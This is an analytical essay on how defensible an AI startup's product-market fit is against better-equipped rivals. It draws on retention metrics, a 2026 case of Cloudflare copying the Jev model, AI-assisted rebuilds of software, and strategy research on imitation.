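# Can a Better-Equipped Rival Copy a Startup's Product-Market Fit? Judging Defensibility in AI Software Markets

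## What product-market fit is and what a rival would have to copy

Product-market fit is the state in which a product meets a real demand so well that customers keep using it, pay for it and recommend it. Founders and investors see reaching it as a young company's main task. Defensibility, which investors often call a "moat", is a company's ability to keep its customers and profit once rivals can offer a similar product. A product can fit its market well and still be easy to displace.

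The difference now matters more in software because of coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct software with little human help. They have made it much cheaper to build a product somebody else has already designed. A startup that finds something customers want therefore shows every rival what to build, and some of those rivals have stronger AI models, more computing power, more money or more staff.

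### Where the idea comes from

The software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen popularized the term "product-market fit". *Product/Market Fit* (Andreessen, 2007) defines it as "being in a good market with a product that can satisfy that market" and credits the idea to the investor Andy Rachleff. Andreessen divides a startup into team, product and market, and ranks the market first. He defines product quality as how impressive the product is to one person who uses it, and market size as the number of such people and how fast that number grows. He argues that when many customers are waiting, the first viable product will meet the demand and "just has to basically work", but that without customers even an excellent product and team will fail.

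If he is right, an imitator needs only an adequate product to satisfy a market with strong demand. But his essay is about who fills an empty market. It doesn't address whether the first viable product keeps its customers when a second one arrives, so evidence of fit doesn't establish defensibility.

Fit also changes over time. Andreessen's 2007 examples of hopeless markets included videoconferencing, which later became a large business. A company can lose fit faster than it gained it. In *The Four Fits*, Balfour describes how the homework-help company Chegg lost its fit within a few months, and he stresses that people who like using ChatGPT come to expect more of other products too. A startup can therefore lose its market without anyone copying its product.

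### How to tell whether a product has it

Andreessen thought founders could feel product-market fit. With fit, customers buy as fast as the company can supply them, or usage grows as fast as the company can add servers. Without it, word of mouth does not spread, and deals drag on or never close. But Seibel (2016), in *The Real Product Market Fit*, reports that he often meets founders who wrongly believe they have found fit and then hire and spend too early. Two measurements are commonly used to check for it.

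One is retention, the share of customers, or of their spending, that remains after a given period. Suppose 1,000 customers start paying $20 a month in January. After three months, 400 are left, still paying $20 each. After twelve months, 360 are left, now paying $30 each. Customer retention is 40% at month three and 36% at month twelve. Monthly revenue from the group falls from $20,000 to $8,000, then rises to $10,800, so revenue retention is 40% and then 54%. Alex Schultz, who worked on growth at Facebook, says in *Lecture 6* that if the share of customers still active falls and then levels off, the company has product-market fit "for some subset of market". If the share keeps falling, the company is only replacing the customers it loses.

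The words "some subset" matter, because a curve can level off at a handful of enthusiasts. Many people also pay for an AI product for a month or two out of curiosity. Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), in *Retention Is All You Need*, call them "AI tourists". Using figures from dozens of AI companies, they found that the curve most often begins to flatten around month three, and they propose dividing month-twelve revenue by month-three revenue to measure how committed customers behave. In the example above that gives $10,800 / $8,000, or 135%, which looks far better than 54%. Both figures are correct, and an assessor should ask for both. Rodriguez and Immerman work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, and their benchmarks come from top performers. They also warn that customers on annual contracts can look loyal only because they cannot leave yet, so usage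 is a better guide for those customers.

The other measurement is a survey question devised by Sean Ellis, a marketer who worked on the early growth of Dropbox and LogMeIn. He asks existing users how they would feel if they could no longer use the product, and looks for at least 40% to answer "very disappointed". In *Startup Marketing*, a collection of his earlier posts, Ellis (2012) admits that the threshold is "a bit arbitrary". He based it on a comparison of nearly 50 startups. Those that struggled to attract customers always scored below 40%, while most of those that did well scored above it. He adds that the disappointed users must represent a market large enough to support a business.

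Among the startups Ellis compared, a score above 40% was more telling than one below it, since no struggling company reached 40% while some successful ones fell short. Kromatic's *Product Market Fit Survey* takes nearly the opposite view: a score below 40% probably means that a product lacks fit, but a score above it is no guarantee. Caution about high scores is sensible, because Ellis set the threshold after seeing the results, and other companies may not split so cleanly. A separate guide, Kromatic's *Product-Market Fit Survey*, sets 30 responses as the minimum and 100 or more as a defensible number. Even with 100 randomly chosen users, a score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and with 30 users it is about 17. The survey also misses users who have already left. In the retention example, asking Ellis's question at month twelve would reach the 360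 who stayed and none of the 640 who left.

Both measurements have a more serious weakness as evidence of defensibility, because they record how customers behave, or expect to feel, while no close substitute is on sale. A user who would be very disappointed to lose a product may still be content with a good copy of it. Retention figures from after a credible rival launched are more informative, where they exist.

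### Why annualized revenue is a weak signal

Outsiders seldom see retention curves. They see annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue, which is normally the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A startup whose monthly revenue starts at $100,000 in January and grows by $100,000 each month earns $1.2 million in December. It can then announce annualized revenue of $14.4 million, although its revenue for the year was $7.8 million.

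Annualized and actual revenue can differ widely in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Its actual revenue for the first six months of that year was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). An annualized figure can also understate later revenue. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, which at a constant pace would have meant $4.5 billion over the first six months of 2026.

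One unusual month can also distort the number. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites an anonymous report in Axios that one company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month after failing to limit its employees' use. Multiplying that spending by twelve would add $6 billion to annualized revenue. Formulas also differ between companies. Willison quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whose source said that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income.

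A startup's fast-growing annualized revenue may come largely from customers who are only trying the product and won't stay. A rival that takes that growth as evidence of product-market fit can end up copying a product that never had it.

### The market and the rivals in it

AI software markets include three kinds of company. Model labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models and sell access to them. Application companies sell products that run on AI models, often models they pay a lab to use. Most of the startups discussed here are application companies. Incumbents are established software companies that already have customers in a given market. A company can be more than one of these, as Google is.

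In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur give an economic reason why the layers do not stay separate. At least three labs make models that perform much alike, and customers can easily switch between them, so competition pushes the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to look for lasting profit in finished products instead, which brings them into competition with the application companies. They also point out that the labs will face incumbents there with established sales channels and long customer relationships.

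So a startup with a successful product may face three quite different rivals, all of them better equipped in some respect.

Another startup may have better coding agents, or use them better. It can build fast, and it has no older product to protect. But it usually lacks customers, a sales force and a reputation. The original startup can also adopt the same tools, unless the rival has exclusive access to them.

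An incumbent can offer a similar feature to its existing customers, but its existing business is often a handicap. Balfour notes that companies that charge for customer-support software by the seat, a fee for each employee who uses it, now sell to customers with fewer support employees. Such an incumbent may be slow to copy an AI product because the copy would reduce its own sales.

A model lab may be both a startup's supplier and its competitor, so the startup's payments for model access help fund its rival. In October 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it may compete with application startups "from time to time" in "select categories" (Tech.eu, *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups*, 2026). One example is Jasper, a startup that generated written content and reached a valuation of $1.5 billion by late 2022. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton professor Kartik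 Hosanagar thinks ChatGPT undercut Jasper's business almost overnight because Jasper's appeal came from a model that any competitor could also use.

### Three things "copying" can mean

People who disagree about whether a product can be copied are often talking about different things. Consider a hypothetical product that reads the invoices a company receives and enters them in its accounts.

A rival has copied the features when its product accepts the same files, shows a similar approval screen and connects to the same accounting systems. Anyone with an account can check these features against a list. How long the copying takes depends mostly on engineering.

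Whether a rival has matched the quality in use is harder to observe. Its product must do as well on the customer's real invoices, including creased scans and ones with the tax in the wrong column. A demonstration on clean examples proves little, so the test is to run both products on the same batch of real invoices and count the errors.

A rival wins customers when they switch to it or when new customers choose it over the original. Whether a finance department switches depends partly on its habits, its trust in the vendor, and its switching cost, which is the money, time and risk of moving from one product to another. Some customers will use both products at once, which economists call multi-homing. In a young market, most future customers have not chosen a product yet. They have nothing to switch from, so a rival can overtake a startup without taking any of its customers.

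A rival can take a startup's customers without copying its product. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, but it met enough of the same demand as Jasper's product to draw customers away. A rival may also reproduce every feature, match the error rate and still sell very little. Hosanagar advises investors to stop judging AI companies by current performance, because it is "easily replicated". Narayanan and Kapur argue that products, unlike models, are not interchangeable, for technical, contractual and behavioral reasons. The two claims are compatible if Hosanagar's is about quality and theirs is about customers.

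Product-market fit is a relation between one product and a group of customers, so strictly speaking a rival can't copy it and has to establish its own. The rival does, however, learn from the startup that the customers exist.

### What a successful launch gives away

That knowledge is expensive to acquire. Andreessen writes that a startup should do whatever is required to reach fit, including replacing staff, rewriting the product or moving to a different market, and many startups fail before they get there. An imitator that waits for one to succeed avoids most of this cost, as well as the cost of the failed attempts.

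Ellis described the tactic in 2009. A "Market Builder" spends heavily to make people aware of a new kind of product and must charge high prices to cover the spending. A "Market Drafter" follows with a much better deal, often a free version, and picks up customers whom the builder's advertising has already persuaded. Ellis said he preferred to be the drafter when he could. He added that the tactic works only while somebody else is investing aggressively in the category, and that in the long run the builder must either make its product different enough to justify the price or cut the price.

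Imitators can learn the business methods too. In a post that Venture Hacks reproduces, Ellis warned that accelerating growth attracts competitors who can replicate the ways of finding and charging customers that a startup worked hard to invent. Some information stays private, including retention curves, failed experiments and the reasons particular customers left, so a rival who can see the product must often guess why the startup built it that way.

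### The question and the order of the steps

An assessor has to judge whether enough customers will stay with the startup, or still choose it, to keep it profitable once a particular rival can offer a similar product. The answer depends on the rival, because a lead that protects the startup against another startup may give it no protection against the company that supplies its model.

The assessor first checks that the startup has product-market fit to defend, using retention and survey figures together. The next step is to estimate how long a rival would need to rebuild the product, because that is how long the startup has to build up other advantages. The assessor then asks what the rebuilt product would still lack, starting with knowledge and customer trust, which take time to accumulate, and then usage data, the records of what users did with the product. The next questions are how hard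 it would be for customers to leave and how strong the rival's distribution is, meaning the channels through which it can reach them. Dependence on a model supplier comes last, because a supplier that becomes a competitor can undo an otherwise favorable answer. After these steps, the assessor can combine the estimates into a judgment about one company and one rival.

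## Estimating how quickly a rival can rebuild the product

An assessor can use measurements of imitation from long before coding agents existed as a baseline. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used firms' estimates for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries to compare the cost and time of innovation with those of imitation. The estimates covered everything from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long.

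The ratios varied widely around these averages. In about half of the cases the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%. In roughly one case in seven the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how that the imitator lacked.

At 70%, a startup that took two years to develop its product would have a lead of almost 17 months. Software doesn't require building a factory, so its ratio was probably lower even before coding agents. Two cases from 2026 suggest how much lower it can now go.

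### Jev and its copies

Jev is an AI model that the startup TypeSafe AI opened to early users on September 15, 2026. A program sends it a description of a situation, such as a support ticket, along with some questions. Jev answers each question with a yes-or-no probability, a choice from up to 255 options or a score on an ordered scale, plus a number for its confidence. It does not write text. A company can use it to send tickets to the right team and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, reports a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word), with no charge for output.

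Developers took up Jev very quickly. Within 24 hours it had reached 13% of the paid teams on Vercel, whose AI Gateway gives developers one connection to many models. No model had spread faster there. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that developers created more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev on GitHub in five days. Deutscher's *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (2026) reports that about a third of the Fortune 500 had adopted the model by October 9. These figures measure how many people and companies tried Jev, not how many kept using it, and a large company may count as an adopter because one team experimented with the model.

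The best-known copy came from Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that speeds up and protects websites and sells access to AI models on it. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) appeared on October 1, 16 days after Jev's launch. Neely (2026) credits the comparison in his title, *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks*, to Michelle Chen, who runs Cloudflare's AI platform. By his account, she was praising TypeSafe, whose launch had already settled the hardest questions of what to build and how other programs should connect to it. Neely is summarizing an interview secondhand, but the release dates fit the two weeks.

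Cloudflare copied Jev's programming interface. Its model, Clef, accepts the same three types of question, so a developer can move an existing Jev integration by changing the address the program calls and the model name, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*. Cloudflare could not copy the model itself in the same way, because TypeSafe had published neither Jev's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) nor a model card describing the model and its tests. TypeSafe trains Jev on synthetic data that it generates itself. Cloudflare instead adapted Qwen3.8-27B, a model that Alibaba lets anyone download, according to Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026). It also released Clef's weights.

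The table below shows how well the copy performed. The GPQA Diamond scores come from Le Fil IA, and the rest of the Clef figures come from Cloudflare. BANKING77 and CLINC150 test whether a model can sort short customer requests into set categories, and GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions.

| Measure | Jev | Clef | Clef-flash (smaller version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, score out of 100 | 79.7 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
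| CLINC150, score out of 100 | 89.3 | 97.4 | 66.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, score out of 100 | 78.3 | 48.0 | – |
| Median response time | 524 ms | 209 ms | 39 ms |
| Price per million input tokens on October 1 | $0.042 | $0.240 | $0.090 |

Clef was better than Jev at sorting requests, much worse at hard reasoning, and nearly six times as expensive. A customer who routes bank queries might prefer Clef, the copy, while one who needs difficult judgments would be worse off switching to it.

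Cloudflare chose which benchmarks to highlight, so those results deserve some skepticism. It also reports that Clef beat Jev in three of the four areas of TypeSafe's workflow tests, including invoice processing. This is better evidence because TypeSafe, Cloudflare's rival, wrote the tests. But Botmonster Tech notes that the reference answers in those tests are the averaged answers of two other AI models. A high score therefore means agreement with those models, and a customer's accountant might disagree with their answers.

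The highlighted scores also leave out calibration, which TypeSafe considers the whole point of the product. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A company that acts automatically on every answer above a confidence threshold depends on calibration, and two models with equal accuracy can differ widely on it. Someone comparing the two products for a real customer would have to test it separately.

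Le Fil IA counts at least 20 alternatives from other companies in about four weeks, with prices as low as $0.01 per million tokens. OpenAI released one on October 6, though it used its own request format. The count is approximate because Le Fil IA's software writes its articles without human review, in this case from a report by the outlet MarkTechPost. According to the article, sellers published nearly all of the scores, and the tests cannot be compared with one another. In the one comparison that covered several companies' models, an alternative called Von 1.2 scored 0.422 for accuracy against Jev's 0.932, but the company that ran the comparison also sells a competing model. Rivals can announce an alternative within four weeks much more easily than they can build one as good as Jev.

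Cloudflare kept releasing models after making the copy. On October 9, Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) announced a version that also handles audio and video. The same day, the company cut the price of Clef-flash to $0.038, just below Jev's. To afford this, it lowered the maximum input from 64,000 tokens to 24,000, a length that only 0.24% of requests had exceeded. Ten days later, it introduced a different kind of model, which extracts data from unstructured documents and uses it to make estimates and forecasts (Cloudflare's *Introducing Clairic, a new System One class of extraction models* (2026)).

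The case is good evidence about how fast a rival can copy features and fair evidence about quality on some tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether TypeSafe's customers left. TypeSafe announced an $870 million funding round eight days after Clef appeared, so its investors evidently did not think the copy had ruined the business, although they may have agreed on terms before they saw it. Cloudflare's changelog lists speeds, prices and scores but not the number of users.

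### What the two-week figure leaves out

Two weeks divided by two years is about 1.9%, or 2.2% using the 16 days between the two launches. Mansfield and colleagues found a ratio of 70%, so by either figure imitation appears to have become more than 30 times faster relative to innovation. The comparison is not like for like, for several reasons.

TypeSafe's two years included finding out what to build. Every imitator saves that time, and the 1981 ratio reflects the saving too. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure how much faster Cloudflare's engineers worked. To judge engineering speed, it would be fairer to compare Cloudflare's time with the time TypeSafe would need to rebuild Jev knowing what it knows now, which would surely be much less than two years.

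The two companies also started from different positions. Cloudflare already had a worldwide network, a service for running AI models and staff who operated it. It began with an open model that did not exist when TypeSafe started work. A rival without these things would have needed more time to build or rent them. The 1981 figures counted the imitator's spending on plant and equipment.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, because a two-week rebuild could take three people or 60. An assessor who wants to know which rivals could afford the work needs to know the team size too.

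People repeat this case because it is extreme. The 1981 study averaged results for 48 products, some of which took longer and cost more to imitate than to invent. A fair average for AI software would have to include the copying attempts that rivals abandoned, which rarely make the news.

The two-week figure is therefore more useful as a lower limit. It applies to a small product with a fully documented interface and a rival that already has most of the underlying technology. A startup in that position should assume its lead will last weeks.

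### Rebuilding Next.js

Cloudflare had run a simpler experiment in February 2026, with a clearer record of the effort. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how one engineer, directing Anthropic's Claude, wrote a replacement for Next.js, Vercel's widely used open-source framework for building websites. The replacement, called vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface and cost about $1,100 in model fees. The engineer's pay would have added perhaps $4,000 for the week, at a salary of $200,000, but the total is still tiny for software of this kind.

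The job was easier than it sounds because Vite, an existing open-source tool, supplied much of the foundation, and Next.js has public documentation, source code and a large set of tests. Cloudflare ported some of those tests and ended up with more than 1,700 small tests of individual functions and 380 tests that ran in a browser. The coding agent could try a change, see which tests failed and try again without asking a person. The tests for most commercial products are private, so a rival has to work out the correct behavior by watching the product, and it will miss cases that nobody thought to try.

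Within days of the release, Vercel reported seven security vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Cloudflare's 94% figure counted the functions that were present but did not measure whether they could withstand an attack, and tests of normal behavior usually miss such faults. A rival may therefore have a working copy before it has one that a bank would agree to run.

### How quickly the tools are improving

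Estimates of rebuilding time from February or even October may already be too long. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks models' "time horizons." A model's time horizon is the length of task, mostly in software, that it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, time horizons will roughly triple every six months and grow tenfold in a year.

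Dividing the size of a product by the time horizon doesn't give a usable forecast, partly because of the 50% success rate. Suppose a product consists of 20 pieces of work, each of which an agent finishes correctly half of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right on the first attempt is about one in a million. But if somebody can reliably tell which pieces failed, and a failed piece has the same chance on each retry, the agent needs two attempts per piece on average, or about 40 in all, many of which can run at the same time. The speed of the rebuild then depends mostly on how quickly and cheaply the rival can detect failures. This is another reason the public tests mattered so much for vinext.

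METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Much of the work on a product has no such answer at the start, such as deciding what to do when an invoice lists two different totals. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long customers, auditors or regulators take. The trend does support a narrower forecast, that the engineering a rival can specify and check will keep getting faster and cheaper.

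### What the law prevents

When engineering no longer slows a rival down, the law offers limited help for most software, because legal protection covers particular things, while customers usually want the function.

Copyright protects a program's code but not the idea behind it or its method of operation, so a rival may generally write its own program that does the same job. The hardest question concerns interfaces, the agreed names and formats through which programs call one another. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered about 11,500 lines of Java interface code that Google had copied for its Android phone system. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the lines and held that Google's use was fair. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, so the decision is not a general permission to copy interfaces. Still, a rival that writes new code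 to accept the same requests copies less than Google did. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright does not protect a program's functionality.

If a coding agent reproduces a passage of somebody's protected code, the company that ships it may be liable, even if no employee ever saw the original. A careful rival will keep the startup's source code away from the agent and check the output for matches. Cloudflare faced little of this risk with Next.js, because the Next.js license allows others to reuse the code.

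A patent can protect a method even against a rival who invents it independently. But since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), US courts have refused patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer, which rules out many software claims. A patent also usually takes around two years to be granted, and a rival may be selling its copy for most of that time. Mansfield and colleagues found that patents raised the cost of imitation by only about 7% in electronics, compared with about 30% in drugs. A startup's new training method may be worth patenting, though the application will eventually disclose how it works.

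Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to hide, such as training data or how a model was built. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who discovers it independently or works it out by studying a lawfully obtained product. TypeSafe is sensible to keep Jev's design secret, but Cloudflare and others could offer a similar service without knowing that design, since they needed only a model that answered the same kinds of question.

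Many terms of service forbid customers to use a product to develop a competitor. A startup can close the account of a rival that breaks this rule and claim damages. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, and a breach can be hard to detect. A rival may also get most of what it needs from public documentation, demo videos and its own customers. The terms matter more when a rival wants to train a model on the product's outputs (distillation).

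An assessor should ask a lawyer which of these rights the startup holds, then estimate how long each would delay the rival. A granted patent on something the rival cannot avoid using might add years, but a ban in the terms of service often adds no time.

### Making the estimate

The evidence so far suggests splitting the rival's work into three parts, because better coding agents speed them up by very different amounts. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) recommend something similar in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*. They rate how replicable a software company's offering is by the effort needed to recreate it, taking into account company-specific data, integrations, domain knowledge and regulatory requirements. They separately rate whether AI could replace the benefit that customers pay for, as ChatGPT did for some of Jasper's customers.

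The assessor first lists everything a customer can do with the product, using the documentation, a trial account and the public list of updates. These visible functions are the part of the product most like Next.js, and coding agents rebuild them fastest.

The hidden engineering includes whatever keeps the product accurate, secure and available: handling odd inputs, recovering from failures, protecting against attack, and testing all of these. Outsiders tend to underestimate this work because they cannot see it, and founders may exaggerate it. An investor with access to the company can ask for its list of past faults and count how many would have affected a paying customer. An outsider can look at public incident reports, complaints in support forums and job advertisements.

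The outside approvals are whatever the rival needs from other organizations before it can sell, such as a license, a security audit, a listing in another company's app store or permission to connect to a bank's systems. Agents can prepare the paperwork, but the other organization determines how long approval takes.

Suppose customers of the hypothetical invoice product insist on a security audit in which the auditor watches the running system for three months. The table uses invented figures to compare a new startup with an incumbent that already sells accounting software and has passed the audit, but has to fit the invoice feature into an older product.

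| Work, in weeks | New startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible functions | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden engineering | 8 | 12 |
| Outside approvals | 13 | 0 |
| Total, if each part must follow the last | 23 | 14 |
| Total, if engineering becomes twice as fast | 18 | 7 |

Better agents halve the incumbent's time but shorten the startup's by only about a fifth, because the audit takes up most of what remains. The product therefore has a different lead over each rival. If some of the work can overlap, the assessor should add up only the times in the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another.

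The estimate should also include the time a rival needs to notice the product and decide to copy it, which at a large company can be longer than the engineering time. Jev's adoption made news within a week, so rivals were unlikely to overlook it for long. A product that grows quietly in a dull industry may have months before a rival with resources notices it. The estimate should end when the rival has something customers would pay for.

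Where the stakes justify it, an investor can replace part of the guesswork with a trial. After a lawyer has checked the startup's terms, one engineer with current coding agents spends a week rebuilding the main functions from public information. Both products then process the same sample of difficult cases. The investor records the model fees, the number of times the engineer had to step in, and the two error rates. The trial will not reveal every hidden part of the product, but it will show whether the visible part takes days or months to rebuild. A large gap in error rates suggests engineering that the list missed.

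Each line of the estimate should give a low and a high figure and note the basis for them. Mandl and colleagues rate confidence separately from the score, so that a guess does not look as solid as a measurement. Their framework is a proposal that has not yet been empirically validated, but the practice is good. The assessor should also date the estimate, because on METR's trend the engineering figures may be badly out of date within six months, while the time an auditor needs will probably be about the same.

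## Finding what a rebuilt product still lacks

A rival's copy may perform every function on the list and have the auditor's approval, yet customers may still find it worse than the original for reasons the list doesn't show. Business strategy researchers have offered several explanations since the 1980s, and three apply directly to software. The product's parts may depend on one another so closely that small copying errors do great damage. Perhaps nobody, including the founders, knows exactly why the product works. Some of what customers value may take years to build, however much the rival spends. All three explanations are older than coding agents, so an assessor also has to ask how much advances in AI tools weaken each one.

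### Choices that depend on one another

*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) uses a mathematical model to study copying, varying the number of choices in a strategy and how strongly those choices affect one another. The model leaves out scarce resources and threats of retaliation, so any difficulty in copying comes from complexity alone.

If a rival has 20 choices to copy and a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the choices didn't affect one another, the rival would still get 18 right on average and enjoy about nine-tenths of the benefit. But when choices interact, one mistake can spoil others that the rival copied correctly. Rivkin found that imitators of a complex strategy suffer large penalties for small errors, which helps explain why some winning strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can study them.

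Suppose the invoice product enters an invoice automatically when its model's confidence is at least 95%, and sends the rest to an employee. Of 1,000 invoices, it enters 800 automatically, with 8 errors. A rival copies the 95% setting, which suits only the original product's model. The rival's model gives confidence figures that are too high, so its product enters 900 invoices automatically, with 54 errors.

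Better AI tools weaken this protection in some places. A rival with good coding agents will copy visible choices more accurately, and at 99% accuracy for each choice, its chance of getting all 20 right rises to 82%. It can also search for a good combination of its own instead, but Rivkin shows that such a search is hard. A company that improves one choice at a time tends to get stuck on a "local peak", a combination that no single change would improve although a very different one would do better. The rival can't test every combination either. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow about a million combinations and 30 allow about a billion, so testing a thousand times faster would let it cover only ten more choices. But it only needs a combination that customers like as much as the original, and agents can help it move off a low peak by building several very different versions to compare.

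The rival needs a score to compare versions. It can count errors on a batch of test invoices within minutes, but it must wait a year to learn whether finance departments will still rely on the product then, however good its agents are. Complexity therefore protects a product best where the rival can judge the choices only by seeing how customers use the product.

The startup may also have an advantage in using its knowledge in new settings. *Reproducing Knowledge*, a later simulation study of the same problem, compares a company repeating its own success in a new setting with a rival imitating it. It reports that simple strategies are easy to repeat and to imitate, while very intricate ones are hard to repeat or imitate. With moderately intricate strategies, the owner can repeat what the rival can't imitate, provided the owner has better information about the original success. The invoice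 startup might use this advantage to expand into expense claims. Tangling the design on purpose would be unwise, though, because *The Dual Role of Modularity* (2008) describes a trade-off between designs that deter imitators and designs that help a company find better strategies.

### When nobody knows why the product works

In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) called uncertainty about what makes a business efficient "causal ambiguity." In their model, companies enter a market one after another without knowing how efficient they will be. Some then earn more than others indefinitely, even without economies of scale or power over prices. Outsiders stop entering even though the industry earns unusually high profits.

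Suppose an attempt to enter a market costs $1 million, and one attempt in ten produces a business worth $8 million. The average attempt returns $800,000, less than it costs, so a sensible company stays out even though it can see the successful firm prospering.

People may use an AI writing assistant every day because of the model's tone, the speed of its answers, its memory of earlier drafts or the enthusiasm of a few early users who recommended it to colleagues. The startup's own staff may disagree about which of these matters. This uncertainty, called causal ambiguity, can protect the startup because a rival would have to guess what to copy. It can also hurt the startup, whose staff would have to guess why usage dropped after its supplier replaced the model.

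In *Defensibility & Competition*, the investor Elad Gil explains why founders seldom simply copy a young company that is doing well. One reason is that outsiders often can't tell real success from hype. Another is that founders who do copy like to make their own changes to the product, which Gil thinks tend to make it worse. Rivkin's model would predict this when choices interact.

Cheaper building weakens the protection a startup gets from causal ambiguity, because a rival can try repeatedly without understanding why the original product succeeded. Suppose coding agents cut the cost of an attempt from $1 million to $100,000, and each attempt still has a one-in-ten chance of winning an $8 million prize. The average attempt then returns eight times its cost. Ten attempts cost what one used to, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. This calculation overstates the rival's prospects,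 since an attempt also includes finding customers, which agents may not make ten times cheaper, and each new entrant reduces the prize. The 65% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent.

Ten versions of a product designed by one AI model could all miss the same thing. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that separate sessions with AI models produce similar ideas, because the models draw on much the same training data. The paper also suggests that language models can help a rival learn why customers like a product, because they can read more reviews and complaints than any team could. The difficulty is then deciding which ones matter. But the models find only what people have put into words, so the paper still recommends watching people at work to discover needs that customers can't describe. A startup that has spent two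 years in customers' offices may know things that its reviews don't contain.

### Assets that take time to build

A rival can't buy some of the things it lacks. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that a company can buy many of its inputs but must earn customers' trust "through a history of honest dealings". They compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. A company can open the tap further at any time by spending more on research or service, but the level takes time to rise, and some water always leaks away.

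A company that spends twice as much per year on building an asset, for half as long, often ends up with less of it. Dierickx and Cool call this "time compression diseconomies" and illustrate it with an old joke about an English lord's lawn, which an American visitor could match in soil, seed and watering but not in five centuries of upkeep. They cite evidence that a steady research and development program produces more know-how than one with twice the annual budget and half the duration. They also say that many assets don't behave this way, so an assessor has to examine each one.

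An AI product's reliability record depends partly on how many cases it has handled and partly on how long it has been in use. To show with 95% confidence that a product makes a serious error on fewer than one invoice in 1,000, a company needs to process about 3,000 randomly chosen invoices without a serious error. A well-funded rival can do that in a day, and it can simulate a whole year by replaying a willing customer's old invoices. But a customer may also want to see how the vendor handles a real outage, a change in tax rules, the annual close of the accounts and the withdrawal of the underlying model. More spending does not make those events come sooner, and replaying old invoices does not show how the vendor's staff behave.

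An archive of past work also takes time to build. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consulting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant, which the software company SAP sells to anyone, to 200,000 pages of its own documents about moving clients between systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the archive, and Castellacci concludes that none of them can simply purchase the resulting capability. The argument is strong against a newcomer, but another large consulting firm presumably has its own archive.

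AI can also make such an asset unnecessary. Dierickx and Cool warn that a rival may replace an asset instead of reproducing it. Xerox's large repair network helped it dominate photocopying until Canon designed small copiers that needed much less service, and part of the network lost its value. A general model that already handles unusual invoices well could likewise reduce the value of the rules a startup has collected for handling them. Assets also erode over time. For example, if the invoice company replaces the model inside its product, its two-year record partly describes a system that no longer exists.

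### A fast prototype and slow reliability

These mechanisms fit the argument, made by several writers in 2026, that AI has made first versions quick to produce while dependable products still take a long time. Kim, Kang and Song say in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from creating a venture to developing and refining it. The venture capital firm SignalFire likewise expects reliability standards and customers' trust to come late in a company's life.

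One reason for the delay is that errors take more checking to find as they become rarer. Suppose engineers need about 30 failures to diagnose a problem. At an error rate of 10%, they would find that many in about 300 invoices. At 1% they would need 3,000 invoices, and at 0.1% they would need 30,000. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore takes ten times as much checking as the one before. Agents can do some of the checking, but an agent that misreads an invoice the same way the product does won't notice the error.

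Kim and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They analyzed 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new digital products and users vote on them, and compared solo and team launches before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, mostly because more people launched alone. Among solo launches, the share with no update on the site within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. Teams still increased their share of the daily top ten from 50% to 53%. Votes in the first days measure appeal and are weak evidence of reliability, and the researchers could not see which makers used AI. But the results suggest that easier building did not give everyone an equal chance of success.

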